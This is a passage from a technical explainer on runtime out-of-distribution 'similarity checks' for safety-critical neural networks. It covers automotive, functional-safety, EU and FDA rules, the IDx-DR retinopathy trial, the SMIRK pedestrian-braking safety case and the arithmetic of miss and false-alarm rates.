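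itemis also points out that a second camera of the same type is no protection against a performance limit, because it duplicates the weakness, much like the second runway network in the earlier calculation. A radar would be a better companion for the pedestrian camera.

ISO 21448 is voluntary. In October 2025, ISO marked it for revision and registered a project for a new edition, so its treatment of machine learning may change.

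### Standards for AI in cars and for cars without drivers

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is more specific. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles, and addresses both insufficient outputs and faults. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The full text is for sale, and the public summary and headings give only an outline.

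According to that summary, the ISO specification describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It covers machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. The published headings include safety requirements for the AI system, metrics and thresholds, data, and examples of architectural measures. A similarity check would fit among those measures, but they are only examples, so it would not be compulsory. Neither the summary nor the headings mention such a check or set a permitted miss rate.

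The specification is voluntary, and its successor is in preparation. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publication. That month, ISO (2026) also listed proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

UL, an American safety organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020. The standard covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision, and requires the developer to write a safety case. It lists the topics the safety case must cover but does not prescribe a design or a particular set of tests. Assessors from outside the development team then check the case. *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues, 2019) explains the approach behind the first draft.

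A developer who claims that the pedestrian network works in its ODD must therefore address what happens when conditions fall outside it. The answer could be a similarity check or a second kind of sensor. This flexibility suits a field in which no single monitor works best everywhere. It also makes the result depend on how rigorously the assessors question the developer's argument, because a weak argument can cover every required topic.

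Koopman and colleagues stress feedback from operation, so that both the safety case and the standard can change with experience. UL 4600 gets this feedback through safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. For example, a developer might claim that objects of an unknown type appear at most once in 1,000 kilometres. If the cars record one every 200 kilometres, the claim is false even without an accident, and the developer has to revise the argument or the system. A similarity check could supply this count, although it would miss any unfamiliar objects that it wrongly classed as familiar.

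UL 4600 is also voluntary. A manufacturer can adopt it alongside the ISO documents because it mainly sets out how to argue that a vehicle is safe.

### Functional safety across industries

Many industrial machines have safety functions that protect people when something goes wrong. For example, a light curtain stops a press when a hand breaks the beam. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working, and its basic international standard is IEC 61508. Engineers now want to use neural networks for these functions too, such as stopping a robot arm when a camera detects a person approaching.

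*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) discusses three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it because established functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it.

India adopted the report unchanged, and the full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is the most explicit of the documents covered here about unfamiliar inputs. It explains that developers typically can't verify how a network behaves on out-of-distribution inputs, so an acceptable answer there depends on untested generalisation. The report treats this as a reason to detect such inputs, and its reasoning is close to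 premise 2 of the argument for a similarity check.

According to the report, simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and the order of inputs also matters. For example, a person may appear in an ordinary place in each of two consecutive images from the robot's camera but be three metres further away in the second. None of the activation monitors described earlier would detect this unusual jump if they checked each image separately.

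Input checks are only one of the report's options, though. Its authors list three architectures and note that one of them may be sufficient:

- A conventional backup takes over when a monitor detects a problem in the inputs, the outputs or the network's internal values.
- A supervising function keeps the network's commands within safe limits.
- Several learned components vote on the answer or combine their results.

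The first architecture might use a similarity check. The second doesn't need one if the limits are safe whatever the camera shows. For the robot, a supervisor might cap the arm's speed at a level that can't injure anyone. According to the text, limits that are too simple can make the network pointless, because the machine then behaves like its limiter. An arm that always moves slowly enough to be harmless may be too slow for the factory. In the third architecture, the components need to differ, for example in training data, sensors or development team.

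A developer choosing a monitor has to consider which faults it should detect, how those faults become visible during operation, how well competing monitors perform and what the system should do after a detection. If the monitor also uses AI, the developer has to consider how independent it is from the main network. This is a difficult question for monitors that record activation patterns, because they rely on the internal values of the network they are checking. If the network gets an image wrong but its internal values look ordinary, the monitor will miss the error.

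The Bureau of Indian Standards text also covers data that can shift over time because of a new sensor with a different bias voltage, a change of season or different lighting. Detecting the shift usually leads to an update, which is a safety problem of its own because developers have to know when it is safe to install and how to recognise a failed one. A factory could install the update while the robot is off. A monitor that adapted itself while the robot was running would change the component that the assessors had approved.

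TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information but, unlike IEC 61508, sets no requirements for manufacturers to comply with. Its successor, TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification that would go further. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for properties, processes, techniques and architectures, for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes guidance on the same subjects in Part 2, and Part 3 contains examples.

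The successor was not ready in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April, and DIN lists Part 1 as a project. If the requirements in Part 1 include detecting OOD inputs, machine builders will have a specification closer to EASA's position. Even then, following it would be voluntary unless a regulator or customer required it.

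### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is law, and breaking its rules for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. No article in it mentions a similarity check or requires a system to detect inputs unlike its training data.

The high-risk systems listed in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include safety components of critical infrastructure and of certain products, such as an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. The Act's articles on these systems address unfamiliar inputs in several ways.

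| Article | Duty | Bearing on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, suited to the setting in which the system will operate | Fewer inputs should be unfamiliar |
| 13 | Tell users the expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, where appropriate, what input data the system needs | Users can avoid unsuitable inputs |
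| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it and notice anomalies and unexpected performance | A person may recognise an unfamiliar case |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its environment | The system should cope, or fail safely |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance after release | Failures can lead to corrections |

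Article 15 comes closest to a runtime check. It lists technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory introduction, adds mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. A similarity check with a fallback would fit that description well. But a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty, and a developer could choose boundaries unrelated to training data, such as temperature or speed.

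Article 14 might also give a similarity check a role. A doctor can't easily notice when an X-ray differs from a network's training data in ways that affect its output, because the image may still look ordinary to a person. An indicator on the screen could help. A developer or an assessor could argue that Article 14 supports such a check, but this isn't a settled reading of the law, because the article leaves the means of oversight open.

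Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Only products covered by Section A, which include medical devices, must meet the full set of high-risk requirements. Cars are in Section B, so the Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but the articles in the table don't bind carmakers directly.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable and moved machinery, including the robot arm, from Section A to Section B of the list. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, which is meant to restore the protection lost in the move. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text.

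The postponed dates are now as follows:

- Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from a Slovenian regulator, confirms this date.
- Rules for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act's articles on accuracy, robustness and information to users therefore do not apply to manufacturers of medical software until August 2028. Technical standards written to support the Act could turn its general duties into specific tests, and a product that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Those standards could bring a duty to check for unfamiliar inputs into European practice without any change to the law.

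### American guidance on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most medical devices that carry significant risk can go on sale. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when a device contains AI. Its recommendations aren't binding. An FDA agenda places the final version on its B-list, which has lower priority than its A-list.

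According to the FDA's draft, AI devices can be sensitive to differences between the data used in development and the data they receive in use, which the agency calls data drift, and users may not notice the effect on performance. For instance, if a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the new images may look better to a radiologist while the software makes more mistakes on them.

The FDA's labelling recommendations are mainly about telling people a system's limits. Manufacturers should list compatible equipment and acceptable imaging methods, describe where the development data came from and how many patients they cover, and report performance for important patient groups and equipment types. They should also explain how to check that input data are suitable. The recommendations don't include a runtime similarity check.

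In one of the draft's examples, the training data contain only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, and the FDA thinks users may benefit from knowing this when the software suggests that form as a diagnosis. A doctor could then order another test. But if the software mistakes the rare form for a common one, the doctor has no reason to think of the label's warning. A similarity check might flag the image in both cases, but only if the rare form changes the features that the check compares.

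Manufacturers also need a way to respond when they discover such a gap. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes changes it intends to make later. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow it to retrain a network on images from new scanners, provided that the new version passes specified tests. This shortens the time an input stays unfamiliar, but the manufacturer has to find the gap first.

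### A medical system that can decline to answer

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first AI system of its kind authorised to give a result without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes. If the images are good enough, the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and advises a visit to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and advises another test in a year. Otherwise, it gives no result.

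*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and compared the system's results with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images.

| Measure | Result | Target set in advance |
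|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the system detected) | 87.2% | Above 85% |
| Specificity (share of people without it who had a negative result) | 90.7% | Above 82.5% |
| Share of patients the system could assess | 96.1% | None used here |

The last figure represents 819 of the 852 participants for whom the experts had a usable reference result. The system gave no assessment for the other 33. The consequences depend on what the clinic does with them. If it refers all 33 to a specialist, some make an unnecessary visit. If it sends them home, it misses any disease they have. In the extreme case that all 33 were ill, the share of ill people whom the system detected would fall to about 75%.

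The system missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease whom it assessed, counted before the statistical adjustment that gave the 87.2% sensitivity. The software had accepted all 25 patients' images as good enough but then gave an incorrect answer, which the quality check wasn't built to detect.

The check covers focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right area of the retina is visible. It would probably reject a photograph of a hand, but it doesn't compare the image with the diagnostic software's full training set. Like the solar image, a sharp, well-lit photograph might have unfamiliar content, such as scars from laser treatment or an unusual disease. Slightly blurred images, meanwhile, may be common in the training data, and the software may handle them well.

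The FDA dealt with much of the rest by limiting how the system could be used. It authorised the system for people aged 22 or over, with one model of camera, and excluded anyone who had received laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. The camera rule is easy to enforce and keeps out images from unfamiliar cameras. The laser treatment rule depends on clinic staff asking and the patient remembering. If the patient answers wrongly, an image of a treated eye may still pass the quality check.

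### Three ways to deal with unfamiliar inputs

These rules use three approaches, often together: a runtime check, limits on use, and surveillance after release. The table shows how each appears in the documents whose public text is detailed enough to compare.

| Document | Runtime check | Limits on use | Surveillance after release | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Can trigger a fallback | Functional restrictions | Monitoring in the field | Voluntary |
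| UL 4600 | One possible argument in the safety case | A defined ODD | Safety performance indicators | Voluntary |
| TR 5469 | Reasons and methods for detecting OOD inputs | Operating domain with clear boundaries | Field data and incident reports | Information only |
| AI Act | Fail-safe plans, with no similarity check named | Instructions for users | Compulsory monitoring | Law, with postponed dates |
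| FDA draft | None in the labelling recommendations | Compatible equipment and stated limitations | Monitoring and planned updates | Recommendation |

Limits on use are the simplest safeguard when the dangerous condition, such as the wrong model of camera, is easy to name and recognise. As with the runway finder, they don't help against conditions that nobody foresaw.

Surveillance can reveal conditions that nobody foresaw, but only after they occur. Suppose a new type of low, covered scooter goes on sale, and a carmaker's pedestrian-detection networks fail to trigger braking for it ten times a day across the fleet. If the carmaker hears of one failure in ten and needs ten reports to see the pattern, it will find the problem after ten days and about 100 failures.

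Of the three, only a runtime check can react to the first scooter. If the cars meet the scooter 100,000 times a day and the check flags half the encounters, it will produce 50,000 warnings on the first day. It would also prevent about half the failures, if the car can respond safely and failures are equally common in flagged and unflagged encounters. The carmaker could use the warnings to find the pattern within a day, then collect new training images or restrict the system. A check with a high miss rate may therefore still be useful for surveillance, even when it is too weak to justify relying on the network.

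The value of a runtime check depends partly on how quickly an error does harm. If a clinic misses retinopathy, many of those patients will be tested again the following year, while the disease is still treatable. A car approaching a pedestrian has perhaps a second or two, which is too short for a label or a later update to help. The car therefore has a stronger need for a runtime check, but the public text of the road standards leaves the choice to the manufacturer.

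## How a similarity check enters a safety case

A manufacturer that chooses a similarity check has to show in the safety case that the check makes the system safer. Few complete safety cases for learned components are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one, published in full with the software and the images. It covers SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that Swedish companies and research institutes built for a driving simulator. One of the two main requirements on SMIRK's learned component is to reject false detections that are unlike its training data.

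### The six stages of AMLAS

The SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a University of York method for writing a learned component's safety case while the component is being developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument and its evidence.

1. Scoping: engineers work out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
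2. Requirements: they translate these into requirements that they can test a network against. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position", for example, becomes a limit on how far the box that the network draws may exceed the size of the person.
3. Data: they collect separate images for development, internal testing and final verification, and show that the images suit the requirements.
4. Learning: they train the network and justify their choices.
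5. Verification: people who did not develop the network test it on images that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment: engineers install the network in the system and show that the system stays safe when the network's inputs or outputs are wrong.

A similarity check belongs mainly to the last stage, where the argument has to support the claims that the system can detect dangerous errors during operation and that it responds acceptably when it detects them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking statistically that inputs are close to the training data. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), which presents a later version of the method, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues also ask developers to record their assumptions about the inputs and to plan how the system will recognise that it has left its safe scope.

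AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so a hazard that nobody identified can go unnoticed through all six stages. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that gave correct diagnoses but marked too little of the diseased tissue. The developers discovered this hazard only during deployment. A similarity check might not have helped, because the images could have resembled the training data.

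### From hazard to requirement

SMIRK assists drivers on single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its developers identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK fails to detect a pedestrian, who may die, although the driver can still brake. The second is ghost braking, where SMIRK brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

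The system requirement, which covers both hazards, is that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers derived two requirements from this. SMIRK must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds (the "if"), and it must reject false detections that don't resemble the training data (the "only if").

The requirement to reject unfamiliar inputs addresses only some causes of ghost braking, because a network can also mistake something familiar, such as an ordinary shadow, for a person. Another requirement therefore allows the component at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. Other limits restrict how often it may miss a real pedestrian.

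### Where the check sits and how it works

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it reports one, the similarity check compares that part of the image with the training data.
4. A set of simple rules tests whether the result is plausible, for instance because pedestrians don't fly.
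5. If the detection passes both tests, SMIRK brakes.

The check therefore runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, and it can cancel braking but never start it. It can reduce ghost braking, but it cannot reduce the number of missed pedestrians and may increase it.

The check is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The measure of unfamiliarity is the average squared difference between the original values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x′ᵢ:

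error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object on the road changed the error too little to stand out from the background. They then used only the area where the network had found a pedestrian, stretched to a standard shape. The final check is therefore suited to strange objects, and developers also worried about fog would need another check for the whole image.

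SMIRK rejects a detection if the autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. The developers chose this threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly equalled the number of outliers among them. Equal numbers don't guarantee that the check rejects the right images. If 100 of 10,000 images are outliers, a threshold that rejects 100 images might reject 80 outliers and 20 pedestrians. The outliers were also all plain cylinders, so the threshold reflects how well the autoencoder rebuilds cylinders.

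SMIRK doesn't use the check for objects closer than 10 metres, where the check couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK also ignores that object from then on, which helps prevent ghost braking. Suppose the check wrongly accepts a strange object in 5% of images. Without this rule, it would have 40 chances to do so over four seconds at ten images a second, and if the images were independent, it would accept the object at least once with a probability of 87%. But the rule also means that if the check rejects a real pedestrian, SMIRK won't reconsider in the next image, a tenth of a second later.

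### What the tests found

The developers divided the simulator's eight human figures and five basic shapes among the data sets. The development images showed two men and a woman in everyday or business clothes, plus cylinders. The internal test used another man and woman, spheres and cones. A separate team used a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids for the final verification. The table gives the results for objects within 80 metres. A false detection is a box that doesn't overlap enough with a real pedestrian.

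| | Internal test, network alone | Internal test, with check | Verification, network alone | Verification, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections in both tests, so the safety case depends on the check. The check worked very well against ghost braking, rejecting every basic shape that the network had mistaken for a person. The few remaining false detections were badly placed boxes around real pedestrians, for whom braking would have been right.

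The price was small in the internal test, where the check rejected only 20 correctly detected pedestrians out of about 101,000. In the verification test it rejected 2,762 out of about 152,000, a rate some ninety times higher. About 92% of these rejections were of the construction worker. The check had done its job, in a sense, because no construction worker appeared in the development images. But the network had recognised him almost every time, so he was like the snow image, unfamiliar and yet within the network's abilities. (The child and the businesswoman were also new, and the check rarely rejected them.)

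All 2,762 rejections happened within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to recover. They raised the share of images in that range with a missed pedestrian from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the 7% that the requirements allow. The result for consecutive images is more troubling, because the written requirement allows the component to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, and with the check this happened in 2.3%. Borg and colleagues counted the requirement as met because their table of results gives the limit as 3%. A reviewer would have to ask which limit is right.

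The team also tested the complete system. SMIRK braked in all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian was only 15 or 20 metres away at the start. SMIRK never braked in 13 scenarios with basic shapes. Repeating the scenarios with small random changes gave the same verdicts.

### Limits of evidence from a simulator

SMIRK's developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Apart from moving clouds, nothing in the simulator changes or appears unless someone scripts it. Borg and colleagues consider this a particular weakness for non-pedestrian examples. A real camera would record deer, statues, road signs and rubbish in both training and testing.

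This limits the evidence for the similarity check more than the evidence for the rest of the system. A simulator can show how the network handles people at different distances and speeds, but it can't produce an object nobody thought of, because somebody has to choose every object in it. The radar data were also simplified. Every pedestrian had the same signature, and every shape had the signature of a plain sphere, so the results for the whole system might have been different with realistic radar.

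The safety case is still valuable as a worked example because an outside reader can follow the reasoning from ghost braking to a threshold of 0.004, find the construction worker in the results and dispute the conclusion. AMLAS required 34 items of evidence even for such a restricted system.

### How good the check has to be

SMIRK's limits apply to each type of error separately. To see what a check does to the overall failure rate, we can extend the earlier formula with d, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the check rejects:

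failure rate = (1 − q)·e_in + q·(1 − d)·e_out

As before, q is the share of unfamiliar inputs, and e_in and e_out are the network's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the runway illustration, q is 1%, e_in is 0.1% and e_out is 30%. If the check rejects 90% of unfamiliar images, the failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 0.1 × 30% ≈ 0.13%

Without the check it was 0.4%. The table shows other values of d, including the results for a cautious developer who knows nothing about e_out and assumes it is 100%.

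| Unfamiliar images rejected (d) | Failure rate if e_out = 30% | Failure rate if e_out = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40% | 1.10% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 0.60% |
| 90% | 0.13% | 0.20% |
| 99% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 100% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If e_out is 30%, a moderately good check brings most of the benefit. Once d reaches about 67%, unfamiliar images cause no more failures than familiar ones, and once d exceeds 90%, the developer would gain more by improving the network than by improving the check. If e_out could be 100%, raising d from 90% to 99% still nearly halves the failure rate.

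The formula's most important assumption is that the unfamiliar images the check misses are no more likely to cause an error than those it rejects. If the network instead gets every missed image wrong, the failure rate is 0.2% rather than 0.13%, even though d is still 90% and e_out is still 30%. The assumption could easily be wrong, because a solar farm that looks like a runway is more likely than a flock of birds to mislead the network and may also be more likely to pass the check.

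Developers can avoid the assumption if they judge the check by the errors it catches, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. In this unfavourable case, the check catches only two thirds of the errors on unfamiliar images. Hodge and colleagues warn that even a component that works correctly 99% of the time can cause serious hazards.

The formula also assumes that q stays the same in service and that a rejection never causes harm. Whether rejections cause harm depends on how often the check rejects images and on what happens after each rejection.

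### False alarms per hour

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so even a low rate of false alarms per image can mean many false alarms an hour. In the runway illustration, about 35,600 of these images are familiar and the network gets them right.

| Familiar images rejected | Correct answers on familiar images lost per hour |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 4 |
| 0.1% | About 36 |
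| 1% | About 360 |
| 5% | About 1,800 |

The check also rejects correct answers on unfamiliar images, like SMIRK's construction worker. With a d of 90%, it rejects 324 unfamiliar images an hour, and the network would have been right on 227 of them. If the check also rejects 1% of familiar images, the total rises to about 680 rejections an hour, and only 97 of them, or one in seven, prevent an error. The rejections would come in bursts, so the pilots would notice far fewer than 680 separate interruptions.

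Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. A stricter threshold raises both d and the number of false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For SMIRK, the developers could argue that a driver can correct a missed pedestrian more easily than ghost braking. That would support a strict threshold, but only while the driver is paying attention.

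Some designs reduce false alarms without loosening the threshold. SMIRK runs its check only when the radar predicts a collision and the network has reported a pedestrian, so the check can't raise a false alarm on an empty road. Another approach is to ignore changes that don't matter to the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but a check that compares the whole image may reject everything the robot sees there.

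### Evidence about objects that nobody has collected

SMIRK's check rejected all of the mistaken detections from four kinds of shape that were absent from development: spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids. The number of kinds matters more than the number of images, because testing a thousand images of a pyramid gives little evidence of how the check would handle a deer. Even if the four kinds were a random sample of everything a car might meet, four successes out of four would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a check that succeeds on only 47% of kinds. To show a success rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, the developers would need to test 29 kinds without a failure. The actual evidence is weaker, because the developers picked the shapes from a simulator's catalogue rather than at random.

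Dangerous examples are also expensive to collect, and tests with substitutes can be misleading. Hodge and colleagues warn that if a check is built on a large pretrained model, that model's training data may already have included the test objects meant to be unfamiliar. The measured d would then overstate the check's d for objects that are really new.

*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes requirements for a similarity check that are precise enough to test. Every image the check accepts should lie inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the network should be certain about it. The error rate among the network's certain answers must be below a set limit. If the system reports that it is uncertain, its output counts as correct.

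Under this approach, developers can run the network and the check together on a large sample of real driving and count the wrong answers that get through, so they don't need to estimate d, q and e_out separately. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting everything a fleet of cars records over a long period, such as a year, including in conditions outside the ODD. To do this, a manufacturer could first sell the cameras as part of a driver assistance system, which people will use in all sorts of conditions, and later introduce automated driving within a narrower domain.

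This is the most practical way to make up for the lack of unfamiliar examples, but it can still miss rare objects. A test fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 15,000 km a year covers 15 million km. If a certain object appears on average once in 100 million km, there is an 86% chance that the fleet won't encounter it that year. A million customers' cars, each driven the same distance, would encounter it about 150 times a year.

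Cheng and colleagues propose judging whether a network is certain by showing it many slightly changed versions of an image and checking whether its answer stays the same, instead of relying on its confidence score. This exposes answers that depend on tiny details, but not answers that are consistently wrong, so engineers also have to compare the answers with correct labels.

A similarity check cannot enforce some of the limits on a system's use. If engineers approve a car only for Munich, a check that compares images probably can't distinguish Munich from other German cities, but satellite navigation could. Engineers should therefore describe the domain using features that the check can recognise, such as weather or types of pedestrian, and use other sensors to enforce the remaining limits.

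Under the proposal, "uncertain" always counts as correct, so a check that rejects every image meets all the requirements. A safety case therefore also needs a limit on how often the check may reject good answers, and evidence about what happens when it does.

### Whether the network and the check fail together

SMIRK's autoencoder has its own weights, so a fault in the pedestrian network's weights doesn't directly affect it. But both networks were trained on the same images, use the same camera and process the same part of the picture, which the pedestrian network selects. If the training images lack construction workers or contain a labelling mistake, the problem affects both networks.

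The network and the similarity check unavoidably share training data, since the check measures similarity to that data. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence about whether both fail on the same inputs, instead of assuming that they don't. The most useful test is to collect unfamiliar images that the network gets wrong and count how many the check accepts. SMIRK's results provide this count for the basic shapes, where the check accepted none.

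The similarity check and the network also affect each other when they share a computer. Yuhas and Easwaran point out in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* that both need a lot of a car's limited computing power. Giving the check more time can make it more accurate, but leaves less time for the network. Developers might miss this tradeoff if they test each part on its own computer, so they have to test both together on the vehicle's hardware.

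### Assurance for the check itself

Engineers sometimes pair a complicated component with a simpler one that checks it. They can then put most of their effort into the checker, whose code they can trace and test. Many similarity checks don't fit this pattern because they are learned, like the networks they check. Cheng and colleagues argue that the checker needs even more engineering rigour than the network, but Hodge and colleagues say researchers have so far done little to verify such checks for safety-critical use.

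Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would exceed its limit on false detections, so the autoencoder needs its own requirements, data and independent tests. The published case partly meets this need, because the separate verification team tested the network both with and without the autoencoder. The plausibility rules are easier to assess because a reviewer can read them, such as the rule that pedestrians don't fly.

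A broken check may also go unnoticed. If a software fault made the runway finder's check accept everything, nothing would look different on an ordinary flight, but the failure rate would rise from 0.13% back to 0.4%. In aviation, this would count as a latent failure. One simple precaution would be to test the check at every startup with a stored image of something strange, which it should reject.

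Updating a network can also make its similarity check out of date. After engineers retrain a network to handle snow, a check built for the old version may still reject snow, and a record of the old network's activation patterns no longer applies. According to Hodge and colleagues, a change in conditions may require engineers to retrain the check as well as the network.

### Whether a safe fallback exists in time

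A rejection helps only if the fallback is safer than the answer it replaces. Let r be the share of all images that the check rejects and h the probability that the fallback fails after a rejection. The fallback adds r·h to the failure rate. With the figures used for the false alarms, r is about 1.9%. If the fallback fails 5% of the time, the total failure rate rises from 0.13% to about 0.22%, which is still lower than the 0.4% without the check. If the fallback fails more than about 14% of the time, the system would be safer without the check, because the network would have been wrong on only about 14% of the rejected images.

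When the check rejects a detection, SMIRK doesn't brake and relies on the driver as its fallback. It has no display or other way to tell the driver what has happened. At 70 km/h, SMIRK would start to brake 78 metres before a collision. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 53 metres to stop, so the driver has to notice the pedestrian within about 1.3 seconds of the moment SMIRK would have braked. An attentive driver may well have noticed already, but one relying on SMIRK may not have.

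The check also uses some of the available time. In the system tests, SMIRK's recognition component took a median of 22 milliseconds and at most 52, well under the 100 milliseconds between images. However, the longest observed time isn't a guaranteed maximum. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on such checks report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

Handing control to a human is easier when conditions change slowly. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car monitors the light level and returns control to the driver when it becomes too dark for the pedestrian network. At dusk, the car has minutes to do this. When a strange object appears on the road, or when nobody is in the driver's seat, the system needs a fallback that works without a human. Paterson and colleagues suggest switching to another component or to a different operating mode,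 such as driving more slowly. The developer then has to show that the fallback can handle the situations that cause rejections, including those where the unfamiliar conditions also affect the fallback's sensors.

### How people respond to frequent alarms

When the fallback is a person, h also depends on how often the check warns and how often its warnings are false. If six out of seven rejections are false alarms, pilots may learn to ignore the warnings or switch the system off. Hodge and colleagues list operator distrust as a consequence of frequent false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues raise the opposite concern, automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automatic system. A check that almost never warns could encourage pilots to assume that every accepted answer is right.

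A reviewer therefore can't assess the false-alarm rate and the reliability of the fallback separately. A stricter threshold raises d, but it may also raise h by making people less responsive. SMIRK's tests can't show this effect, because scripts controlled the scenarios and no driver took part. Measuring it would require trials in which people experience alarms as often as they would in service, for long enough to get used to them.

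## What similarity checks achieved in aircraft trials

SMIRK's developers tested its similarity check only on objects they had placed in a simulator. Aviation researchers have tried several checks on landing images and on aircraft in flight. The most complete figures come from a study that Dario and colleagues presented at a pattern-recognition conference in Lyon in August 2026. They ran three monitors on one runway-detection network and counted both the errors the monitors caught and the correct answers they rejected.

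### Three monitors on one runway detector

The images came from LARD, a public collection made for research on camera-based landing. The researchers removed every training image from outside the approach cone, then trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tuned it on 1,458 images of five others. They split the images by runway so that near-identical pictures would not end up in both sets. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

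The network, YOLOv5-n, is an object detector small enough to run on an aircraft's computer, and it draws a box around the runway. The researchers counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the correct box was at least 0.7 of the total area the two covered. This test is strict enough that a box of exactly the right size, but a fifth of its width too far to the left, scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, and counts as an error. By this measure, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

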